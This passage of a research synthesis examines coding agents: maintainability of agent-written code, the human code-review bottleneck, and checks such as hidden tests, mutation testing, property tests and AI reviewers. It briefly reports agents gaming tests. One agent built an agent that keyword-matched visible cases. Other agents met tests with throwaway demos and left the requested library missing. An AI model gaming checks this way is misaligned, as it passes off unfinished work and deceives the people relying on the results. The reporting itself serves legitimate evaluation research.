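The broken code added about 9, 15 and 19 percentage points. The difference could be chance for Claude Fable 5 but is clear for the other two. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code didn't help, which makes sense because the mistake was in the files.

The projects were mostly small, language models wrote the requests, and consecutive requests don't always depend on each other. Each mistake could do more damage in a larger program with more connections between its parts, though such a program might also have more tests to catch mistakes.

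### Is agent-written code harder to build on?

Correct code can still be hard to change. If agents wrote code that passed every test but made work harder for whoever came next, problems would build up later without any single mistake to revert.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect with a method called CodeThread. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions that each task would change. An agent rewrote the missing code from a description. The researchers kept the rewritten code only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the task. They then had an agent attempt the task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code.

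Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equally well in one, and better in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the other differences reflect only a few tasks, such as GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark, which amounts to two tasks out of 16. But across all the tasks where agents succeeded with only one version of the code, it was the human version 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

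Standard measures of complexity did not explain the difference. The clearest clue in the code was that agents had changed how it handled bad input. For example, a human's function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. Suppose the online shop's old code refuses an order with no price, and an agent's rewrite treats the missing price as zero. No test covers the case, so both versions pass. The next agent adds a bulk-order page that relies on the shop refusing such orders, and the shop gives goods away. But when Patel and colleagues had a language model trace the failures on agent-written code where the agent had changed such behaviour, it linked only about a fifth of them to the change.

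In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used longer sequences and newer models. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 series of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. They tested five agent programs with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

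Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own earlier changes. When the code also had to pass the tests from earlier tasks, the drop was 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's version already failed earlier tests before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing.

One of these failures involved a library that reads lists of changes to files. An agent had to make the library accept text, but it split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, and the result failed the hidden tests. The next task was to add the same ability to another part of the library. The agent found its earlier code, copied the method, and failed again. When the same agent started the second task from the developers' version instead, it copied their method and passed.

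The disadvantage largely vanished when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues found 619 such cases in which the next task wasn't already solved. In these cases, agents completed the new task and kept the earlier tests passing 2.7 percentage points more often when working from their own code than from the developers' code. The 95% confidence interval, −0.5 to +6.1, includes zero, so this is not evidence of a difference.

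*Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that this comparison can't show how much agents would gain from having their mistakes fixed. The researchers selected the cases where the agent's earlier work had gone well, rather than repairing faulty code at random.

The result also seems to contradict CodeThread's, where the agent's code had passed the existing tests too. The table compares how often agents solved the next task in each study. The SWE-Maintain results in it don't account for whether the agents broke anything else.

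| Study | Agent-written code underneath | Difference from human code, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Passed the existing tests | −13.1 to +6.2, by model and benchmark |
| Pan and colleagues | All | −5.6 |
| Pan and colleagues | Passed all earlier tests | −1.1 (interval −3.8 to +1.6) |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Passed all tests so far | −3.6 to +0.8, by model |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. SWE-Maintain's interval includes a loss of nearly four points, and CodeThread's average drop on bug fixes was about four. CodeThread's larger drops came with features and reorganised code, often across several files, whereas half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than 1,750 lines. CodeThread also used older models. Together, the studies suggest that agent-written code that passes good tests is at most slightly worse to build on in small projects, but may be noticeably worse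 in large ones.

A change that passes the current tests can still cause failures in later tasks. In another SWE-Maintain case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file. The agent changed only the lines that the task used, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code in the project called `xrange` again, and eight of ten tests failed during a task about weekday names.

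### Checking before the next change

Most of the measured harm comes from failures that nobody noticed, so one remedy is to test each change before another builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta tried a minimal version of this. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

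For the three models in the earlier comparison, the next request failed 3–6% of the time after a successful repair and 23–28% of the time after a failed one. Some of that difference must arise because easy mistakes are both simpler to repair and less harmful. Repeating the bare message soon became less useful. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, eight rounds of it raised the share of repaired failures from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message.

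Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the tests costs about a tenth of a cent per check, or two cents for a chain of 20. The agents' own work averaged between $9 and $22 per chain for the five models they priced. The estimate excludes the cost of writing tests that would catch the mistake, which is the expensive part. The researchers took their tests from the projects' later history. For a new feature without such tests, someone has to look at the result.

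## Does the checking move to human reviewers, and can they do it?

Much of the checking moves to people. Companies that adopt coding agents spend far more time on code review, in which a programmer reads a proposed change before it is merged into the main code. Reviewers send many changes back. They also approve some that don't do what they are supposed to, and none of the large studies measures how often this happens.

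### What the tests leave for reviewers

By the time a reviewer sees a change, the loop has already discarded every version that crashed or failed a test. The reviewer usually works from a diff, a display of the lines that the change adds and removes. Several mistakes from the online shop would be hard to find there:

- **The voucher misreading.** The diff shows a sensible calculation and a test that passes. The reviewer will find the mistake only by going back to the request.
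- **Orders that strangers can read.** The fault is a missing line that should check who is asking, and a diff doesn't show missing lines.
- **A checkout page that still uses the old calculation.** The fault is in a file that the agent never touched, so it doesn't appear in the diff at all.

A reviewer's past success does not reliably predict how many of these mistakes they will catch. Suppose that, of 100 wrong changes, 70 have obvious faults and 30 have subtle ones, and that a reviewer catches 95% of the obvious faults and 40% of the subtle ones. Without tests, the reviewer catches about 79 of the 100. If tests remove the 70 obvious ones first, the reviewer catches only 12 of the remaining 30. Fewer mistakes get through, 18 instead of about 21, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from about 79% to 40%.

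Reviewers can't judge some claims by reading the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 performance problems that six agents had tried to fix in 582 projects. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers ran 30 of the merged fixes themselves. Of these, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover.

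The maintainers had approved all 30 fixes, though 30 is too few for a reliable rate and a change in behaviour isn't always a fault. Merged fixes deleted 26% of the lines they changed, compared with 15% for rejected ones, so maintainers may have preferred changes that visibly simplified the code. Deletions are easy to read, but they can remove behaviour that no test covers, as GenProg's patches did.

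The diff also leaves out the attempts the loop discarded. A change that passed only after several failures is usually less likely to be correct than one that passed on the first attempt, but a reviewer can't tell them apart unless the loop reports how many attempts it made.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that 80% of the changes that pass the tests are correct, and that reviewers approve all of those but catch only 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 changes, they approve the 80 correct ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 9% of the 88 merged changes are wrong. More generally, if the accepted accuracy is *A* and reviewers catch a share *d* of wrong changes, the share of merged changes that are wrong is

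(1 − *A*)(1 − *d*) / (*A* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *d*))

Reviewers spend time on wrong changes too. If a review takes *t* minutes, reviewers spend *t*/*A* minutes for each correct change. With 15-minute reviews and half of the changes correct, that is 30 minutes, because the reviewer reads one wrong change for every correct one. The table uses 15-minute reviews and a 60% catch rate in every row. Its top and bottom rows are the easy and hard tasks from the earlier example.

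| Passing changes that are correct | Merged changes that are wrong | Review time per correct change |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 16 minutes |
| 80% | 9% | 19 minutes |
| 50% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| 17% | 66% | 88 minutes |

Failed attempts don't add to reviewers' work, because the loop discards them before anyone reviews them. Retrying still does, because it produces more changes that pass. In an example with 100 tasks, half easy and half hard, one attempt per task gives reviewers about 29 changes, of which 4 are wrong. With up to 20 attempts per task, they receive about 85, of which 32 are wrong, and their total reading time rises from 7 hours to 21. Only half of the extra 56 changes are correct, so reviewers spend 30 minutes for each additional correct change, however cheap the computing is.

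Reviewers who fall behind can read faster or let the queue grow. Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day, enough for eight reviews, and the number of changes doubles to 16. To keep up, the reviewer halves the time per change, and now catches 40% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. If 80% of the changes are correct, about 1.9 wrong changes are merged each day, three times as many as the 0.6 before.

### More code, more review, a little more finished work

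In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured what happened at companies that adopted agents. They used records of code, reviews, calendars and issues, which are tasks that companies log in Jira. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use.

Because companies adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had adopted them with changes over the same period at companies that hadn't yet, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. For example, if review time rose by six hours at the adopters and by one hour at the other companies, the estimated effect would be five hours. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that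 this is plausible because a company's adoption date depends heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take, which has little to do with how fast it is growing.

Their August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. Lines of code rose by 30% after firms adopted agents, but the number of resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. This count could miss some growth in output if issues had become larger, so the researchers estimated how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that issues had become larger.

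Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Some of the August figures in the table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), a machine-written article about the earlier version of the paper.

| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
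|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% (until approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The newer estimate for resolved issues is above the limit set in the August version, so agents seem to increase finished work somewhat after all. But finished work grew only about a third as much as the code did.

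Part of the gap comes from changes that reviewers sent back. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. For every 100 pull requests before adoption there were 123 afterward, but the number with no such request rose only from 87 to about 92. This estimate is approximate because it combines averages, but it suggests that additional rework offset most of the increase in pull requests.

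Companies moved people towards review to deal with this. Woodruff reports that, by the November estimates, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Before reading the revised paper, Woodruff had argued that most teams end up approving changes without really reading them, but he withdrew the claim because of these results. Bug reports would hold steady if reviewers were catching the extra mistakes, but also if there were few extra mistakes to catch. The paper has no data on outages, and companies that pay to track their engineers may be more disciplined than most.

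Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

### Worse code or stricter rules?

If reviewers ask for changes nearly twice as often, the obvious explanation is that agents submit worse code. Pull requests did not get significantly bigger in the August data, so the increase isn't simply due to larger changes. Chen and Stratton's economic model also allows for agents lowering the quality of code that reaches review.

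Stricter approval rules could produce the same numbers. Pipeline Mag describes an interview from the paper in which a junior engineer said that AI-generated code had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve any such code. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week. If companies introduce rules like this when they adopt agents, the difference between adopters and other companies includes the effect of the rules as well as any effect of the agents.

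A rule about who may approve a change would mainly lengthen the wait for a reviewer. Woodruff reports that this wait rose by 59.9%, but the time spent actively reviewing rose almost as much, by 58.5%. The data can't rule out that reviewers were applying a higher standard to code of the same quality. The account of senior approval comes from one of 21 interviews, so it shows that such rules exist but not that they are common.

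A separate dataset shows a similar gap between code and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had moved up to autonomous agents made 180% more commits than they would have without AI tools, but the increase was only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Many GitHub projects have one developer and no reviewer, so review can't fully explain why the extra code didn't lead to as much extra software. Some of that code may have been unnecessary.

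### Quicker reviews in open-source projects

In open-source projects, reviews have become quicker and more lenient, the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found in companies. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), presented at the software-engineering symposium ESEM, compared 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Awan was looking for automation complacency, people's tendency to watch a system less closely once they trust it, and the change in reviews seemed to be a clear case of it.

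But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and their reviews became quicker, less detailed and more lenient too. Awan concludes that the change reflects a wider trend. The differences that remained after this comparison were mostly encouraging. Developers who worked with agents improved slightly on all three measures of testing, put about as much effort into coding as before, and wrote pull-request descriptions that were 76.8% longer.

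The wider trend may be partly due to AI. A developer can use an agent privately in a repository that shows no agent activity, or ask a chatbot to summarise a change instead of reading it. If many of the 228 did so, subtracting their trend would hide part of the effect Awan was trying to measure.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because no team had decided to stop reviewing. He also notes that Faros sells products in this market. The data have no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from the same general drift towards lighter review seen in Awan's result.

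### What engineers say about their own reviews

Surveys show how reviewers see the problem, though not how many mistakes they miss. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in review looking like a problem.

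Most teams still read the code. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. How closely they read is another matter:

- 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do but not every detail.
- 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.
- 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

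A reviewer who only confirms that the tests pass is repeating the automatic check. In that case, *d* in the formula above is close to zero, and the review adds delay without making the merged code more reliable. A reviewer who has read the request and understands the code's purpose, but not its details, could catch the voucher mistake but probably not a discount that rounds the wrong way.

In addition, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote. AI reviewers can find real errors, but an agent that misread the request when writing the code may well misread it again when reviewing. Only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

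The survey respondents' impressions also need checking against records. Two thirds of them said that pull requests had grown, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size in their August data. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared 11,867 pull requests by agents with 44,878 by people in 317 repositories. Both kinds typically changed three files, though the agents' pull requests changed somewhat more lines. Respondents may work at companies where pull requests did grow, or they may remember the few very large ones.

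### Are cheap attempts the cause?

None of these studies counts how many attempts an agent made at each change. Chen and Stratton know when a company adopted an agent and how many pull requests followed, but not whether the agent got each change right the first time or discarded thirty versions. A company whose agents never revert anything could see the same rise in review time because agents write quickly. The adoption studies are therefore evidence that agents add to reviewers' work, but they don't show how much of the extra work comes from trial and error.

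Trial and error could reduce reviewers' workload. A loop that discards failing changes spares reviewers from reading them, whereas an agent that submits its first try leaves reviewers to find failures that a test would have caught. Whether a loop helps or harms reviewers depends on what they would otherwise receive. A loop that makes one attempt and discards failures sends fewer and better changes than an agent that submits everything. If the loop is allowed 20 attempts, it sends more changes than it would with one, and a larger share of them are wrong.

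To separate these effects, researchers could give an agent the same tasks with a limit of one, five or twenty attempts, and send the passing changes to reviewers who don't know which limit applied. The researchers would also need to know which changes were wrong, for example from hidden tests, to count the mistakes reviewers missed as well as those they caught. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of passing pull requests, but this doesn't measure how many faults reviewers overlook.

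### How review can adapt

Osmani attributes the bottleneck to a change in relative speed. Senior engineers used to read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so review kept up. An agent now writes a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph. Osmani doesn't conclude that review is hopeless, and several teams have changed how they do it.

One approach is to have people check the plan before agents write any code. Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes an automated system that produces about 50 pull requests a day, which would take 12.5 hours to review at 15 minutes each. For large features, a person reviews a written specification, ideally with sketches of the screens, and the team then divides the feature into smaller pieces for the agents. A reviewer can spot a misread request much more easily in a one-page specification than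 in the finished code. Cate expected output in November to be about double that of September or October, but does not report how many changes were wrong.

Smaller pull requests also make each decision easier, and a team can revert a mistake in one without losing much other work. In an experiment at Jellyfish itself, 18 engineers who began using an AI reviewer more than doubled their number of pull requests. They weren't writing more code, so the average pull request must have become much smaller. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount to read, though, and it can hide faults that appear only when the pieces work together. It also makes the number of pull requests a misleading measure of output.

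Other teams let software decide which changes a person needs to see. Osmani has agents sort the incoming pull requests on his open-source projects. At Assembled, a software company, the typical wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted agents, and some had dozens of pull requests waiting. Wang (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that it built a reviewer that approves low-risk changes by itself, and calls the early results very promising.

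Whether a change is low risk depends on the damage a mistake could do. Osmani also considers how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it, so a prototype for a dozen users needs much less review than a ten-year-old business system. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure or interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review.

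Reviewing only the high-risk changes can reduce harm and take less time. Suppose 100 changes pass the tests, but 6 of the 30 high-risk changes and 14 of the 70 low-risk ones are wrong. Reviewing every change for 15 minutes takes 25 hours and, at a 60% catch rate, misses 2.4 high-risk mistakes and 5.6 low-risk ones. If the team spends 40 minutes on each high-risk change, catches 90% of the mistakes there, and merges the rest unread, review takes 20 hours and misses 0.6 high-risk mistakes and all 14 low-risk ones. The second approach results in less harm if a high-risk mistake is more than about five times as harmful as a low-risk one.

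This depends on sorting the changes correctly. If the team mistakes two of the six faulty high-risk changes for low-risk ones and merges them unread, it misses 2.4 high-risk mistakes, the same number as before, along with the 14 low-risk ones. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. For example, a one-line change to the rounding of a discount looks harmless and would be merged unread if the team sorted by size. Sorting by subject, as Gill suggests, would send it to someone who knows how the shop handles money.

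The pressure to speed up review will probably grow. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. He warns that a company can reduce its approval times either by making changes easier to understand or by no longer reading them, and that a chart of approval times looks the same in both cases. Counting the faults that reach users would reveal the difference, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations do that. CodeRabbit counts these faults for each engineer, and anyone there who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their work until their record improves.

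## How can the check be made strong enough?

The most reliable way to strengthen a check is to add others that miss different errors. Running the same check twice, or adding one that misses the same errors, helps much less. A proof checker can rule out false passes altogether, but only relative to a formal statement, which someone has to write correctly.

### Multiplying the odds

Each check has a ratio *s*/*f*, the pass rate for correct changes divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. When a change passes several independent checks, these ratios multiply. On the hard task from earlier, where 1% of attempts are correct, a change that passes the tests has odds of 20 to 99 of being correct, or a 17% chance. A second check that accepts every correct change and 10% of the remaining wrong ones has a ratio of 10. This raises the odds to 200 to 99, so 67% of the changes that pass both checks are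 correct.

The 10% must be measured on wrong changes that have already passed the tests. A check that catches nine in ten of all wrong changes may mostly catch those the tests would reject anyway. If it misses many of the same errors as the tests, and so accepts half of the wrong changes that passed them, its ratio is only 2 and only 29% of the changes it accepts are correct.

Neither version of the second check rejects any correct changes, so the loop still needs 100 attempts on average for each one. With the tests alone, it accepts about five wrong changes for every correct one. Adding the weaker second check reduces this to 2.5, and adding the stronger one reduces it to 0.5.

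Few teams know these rates for their own checks. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) decline to combine different kinds of evidence into one score because there is no empirical basis for doing so. They propose a report that lists each requirement, the evidence that the program meets it, and what remains untested.

### Tests the agent can't see

An agent can't fit its code to a test it has never seen. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the builders could see some of the cases, and the researchers kept others from the same pool hidden for grading. When builders tried to improve an existing agent, the version they selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that looked for keywords in each task and followed instructions written for the visible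 categories. That agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Tests also serve as a specification, so hiding all of them leaves an agent with less information about what to build. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that agents without access to the tests built too little of the requested library. Agents with access passed the tests by putting the tested behaviour in a throwaway demonstration, and left the library unused or missing. A sensible compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest.

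A hidden test can still be wrong or incomplete, so who writes it matters too. Sion and April have a separate agent, the verifier, write tests from the specification before the verifier sees any code. They freeze those tests, then let the verifier read the code and add more. If a test fails, the builder doesn't see the test itself, only an example of the failure, such as a payment request that times out and charges the customer twice when retried.

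Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services whose original code was correct. A verifier with a fresh conversation detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, though it occasionally expected the wrong result. The verifier detected no more faults when it used a model from another company, so the benefit in this small study came from the fresh conversation.

Hidden tests lose some of their value if the loop uses them to decide what to keep. The agent never sees them, but over many attempts the loop will still select changes that pass them by luck. A team can keep a final set of tests that it runs only once, as Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues did with their medical images.

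### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. A mutant that passes every test points to something the tests don't check.

Mutation testing could have found the online shop's delivery bug before any customer did. If the tool had changed `total > 50` to `total >= 50`, the three original tests would still have passed. Someone investigating the surviving mutant would have seen that no test covered an order of exactly £50, looked up the shop's promise, and found that the program should have used `>=`.

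A surviving mutant doesn't always reveal a gap in the tests. In the corrected code, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49.99` has no effect, because no price falls between 49.99 and 50. No test can catch that mutant, and someone may waste time trying to write one.

Traditional mutation testing tools make mechanical changes to code, such as swapping one comparison for another. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) instead gives a language model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and has it write faults that those tests may miss. In Yu and colleagues' work on SWE-bench, tests aimed at faults of this kind exposed wrong patches that broader tests had missed.

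Agents can write the missing tests, though results vary. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared ten model configurations and four prompts on 100 Python classes. The choice of model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but explained only about 2% of the variation.

A high mutation score is also imperfect evidence that a suite will catch real bugs. Sion and April cite earlier research that found a correlation between the two, but *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* says the question is still debated, because planted faults may not resemble real ones. Mutation testing also works by altering existing code, so it is poorly suited to detecting missing features.

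The suite has to run once for each mutant. With 200 mutants and a one-minute suite, that takes more than three hours, so a team would probably plant faults only in the lines a change touches, or run this check on the suite once a week instead of on every attempt.

### Checking a rule instead of an example

An ordinary test compares one result with one expected answer, while a property-based test checks that a general rule holds on many generated inputs. A property-based test needs a rule, a generator of valid inputs, and a way to tell whether the program broke the rule.

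The rule for the shop's members' discount could be that it is always within half a penny of 5% of the price. The agent's code, which rounded down, breaks this rule at 45% of prices. A test of ten random prices would miss the mistake about once in 400 runs, whereas the shop's test of three hand-picked orders missed it.

Rules can also cover security, which ordinary tests seldom do. One of Sion and April's examples is that no request by one user may return another user's document, whether the request opens the document directly, lists documents, searches or exports. A generator can test that one rule with thousands of sequences of requests from different users.

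Random inputs are much less useful when a fault affects very few of them, as with the £50 delivery bug. A good generator therefore deliberately includes amounts at and around the threshold.

Language models can now write these tests well enough to find bugs that careful programmers missed. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted faults in 40 Python libraries, using only faults that the libraries' own tests didn't catch, and the best agent found 83% of them. Together, sixteen combinations of model and prompt reliably found 99.5%, because some combinations caught many of the faults that others missed.

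In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried two such systems on ten real programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Some of the other 71 may be real bugs that maintainers haven't examined, and others may be false alarms from a model that misunderstood what the program should do. A wrong rule can cause many correct changes to be rejected, so a person should read the rule before a loop uses it to revert changes.

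### Review by another model

An AI reviewer reads the request and the proposed change, may run code, and decides whether to accept the change. It can object to things no test covers, but how many errors it catches depends heavily on which errors the changes contain.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers in the situation that a reverting loop creates. They collected 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Stricter tests and a further check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

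The best reviewer, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones, at about 12 cents a review. It was therefore about 2.1 times as likely to accept a correct patch as a wrong one (*s*/*f*). As a second check on the hard task above, it would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 17% to about 30%, almost the same result as the check that shared the tests' blind spots. Haiku at low effort accepted 78% of the wrong patches, little better than no reviewer.

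Asking the same reviewer again probably won't help. When the researchers repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, it gave the same verdict as before each time. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 16%, but even then the reviews would be far too dependent on each other to justify multiplying the ratios.

Some of the 55 "wrong" patches may be acceptable. For 32 of them, an AI coder judged that the bug report didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. A reviewer that accepted such a patch may have been right, in which case its true catch rate is higher than the study's figure.

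*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports much better results on easier material. Six models reviewed short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%. Tests can expose the bugs in Farrag's programs, whereas the errors Shen, Zhang and Wang used had already passed the project's tests. A reviewer can therefore do very well on bugs in general and still catch few that a good test suite misses.

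When most code is correct, false alarms can make up a large share of rejections even if their rate is low. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, Farrag's reviewers would reject about 13, and three of those (about a quarter) would be correct programs. If 30 are buggy, only 8% of rejections would be mistakes. In a reverting loop, a false alarm usually wastes one attempt, but a loop that applies the reviewer's proposed fix should run the tests again, because some fixes broke programs that were correct.

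Two larger studies measured how often AI reviewers find known bugs in real pull requests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that contained them. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at about $2.97 per review. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, was 47.7%. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested other models, including GPT-5.2, on 174 pull requests, and the best found about a third of the known defects.

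| Study | What the models reviewed | Wrong code caught | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs with planted bugs | About 99% | 4–6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pull requests with a known bug | 72% (best model) | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | Pull requests with a known bug | About 33% (best models) | Not measured |
| Shen, Zhang and Wang | Patches that had passed the tests | 22–55% | 6–20% |

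It is easier for a reviewer to include a bug in a list of comments than to decide whether to accept a change. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, so a loop that reverted a change whenever the reviewer commented would discard nearly every change. Pereira and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the known defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. They recommend using such agents to help human reviewers rather than to decide what to merge.

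Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, and people and Opus 5 together caught 82.1%. The researchers built the benchmark from roughly equal numbers of bugs that people found before and after merging, so the 50% doesn't measure human skill. Opus 5's catch rate on the bugs that human reviewers had let through, 64.2%, is more informative. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and the models were better at noticing severe bugs and reliability problems, so a person and a model make a better pair than two reviewers of the same kind.

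The models did worse when a bug wasn't visible in the changed lines, and their performance fell by as much as 25.5% in two large company projects. Such projects often depend on knowledge that isn't in the diff or in the model's training. A good result on a public benchmark may therefore overstate what an AI reviewer will catch in private code.

### When separate attempts disagree

If two programs written for the same task give different answers to the same input, at least one of them must be wrong, so comparing their answers can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right one. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) turned this into a check in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, presented at the AI conference AAAI.

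Let *E* be the chance that a randomly chosen program gives a wrong answer to a randomly chosen input, and *I* the chance that two such programs give different answers to the same input. The programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2*E*, so *E* is at least half of *I*. If pairs of programs disagree 10% of the time, at least 5% of the answers are wrong.

The researchers had 16 models write ten programs for each exercise in HumanEval and MBPP, and ran the programs on about 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between a model's programs revealed 66% of the tasks on which they made errors on HumanEval, and 69% on MBPP. The researchers report no false positives for the average task, which the inequality guarantees if every input has exactly one right answer. When a request leaves something open, such as what to return for an empty order, two correct programs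 may differ, which shows that someone needs to clarify the request.

The method misses errors that all attempts share. Suppose a share *w* of the programs give the same wrong answer to an input and the rest are right. Two programs chosen at random then disagree with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*). This is 18% whether a tenth or nine tenths of the programs are wrong, and it is zero when all of them are wrong, just as when all are right. If every attempt at the voucher feature ignores the voucher when it works out delivery, the programs will agree on every order.

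Shared errors were common in the experiment. On MBPP, 30% of answers were wrong on average across all exercises, and 19% were wrong on exercises where a model's ten programs never disagreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11% and 5%. Some of these apparent errors may come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference solutions.

More programs reveal more disagreements, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per exercise revealed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten 72% and fifty 81%. Ten programs cost about two cents per exercise. Making the model's choices more random also helped, because it made the programs less alike.

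A loop that stops at the first pass would have to make a few more attempts from the same starting point to have anything to compare. If the attempts disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong. Kozuchi used each run's tests to choose among patches, but a loop can also show a person the one input on which the attempts differ. Answering "Does a £55 order with a £10 voucher pay for delivery?" takes far less time than reviewing ten diffs.

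These experiments used short functions, whose outputs are easy to compare. The method would be much harder to apply to a whole website, because two versions of it may differ in hundreds of harmless ways.

### Proof as the limiting case

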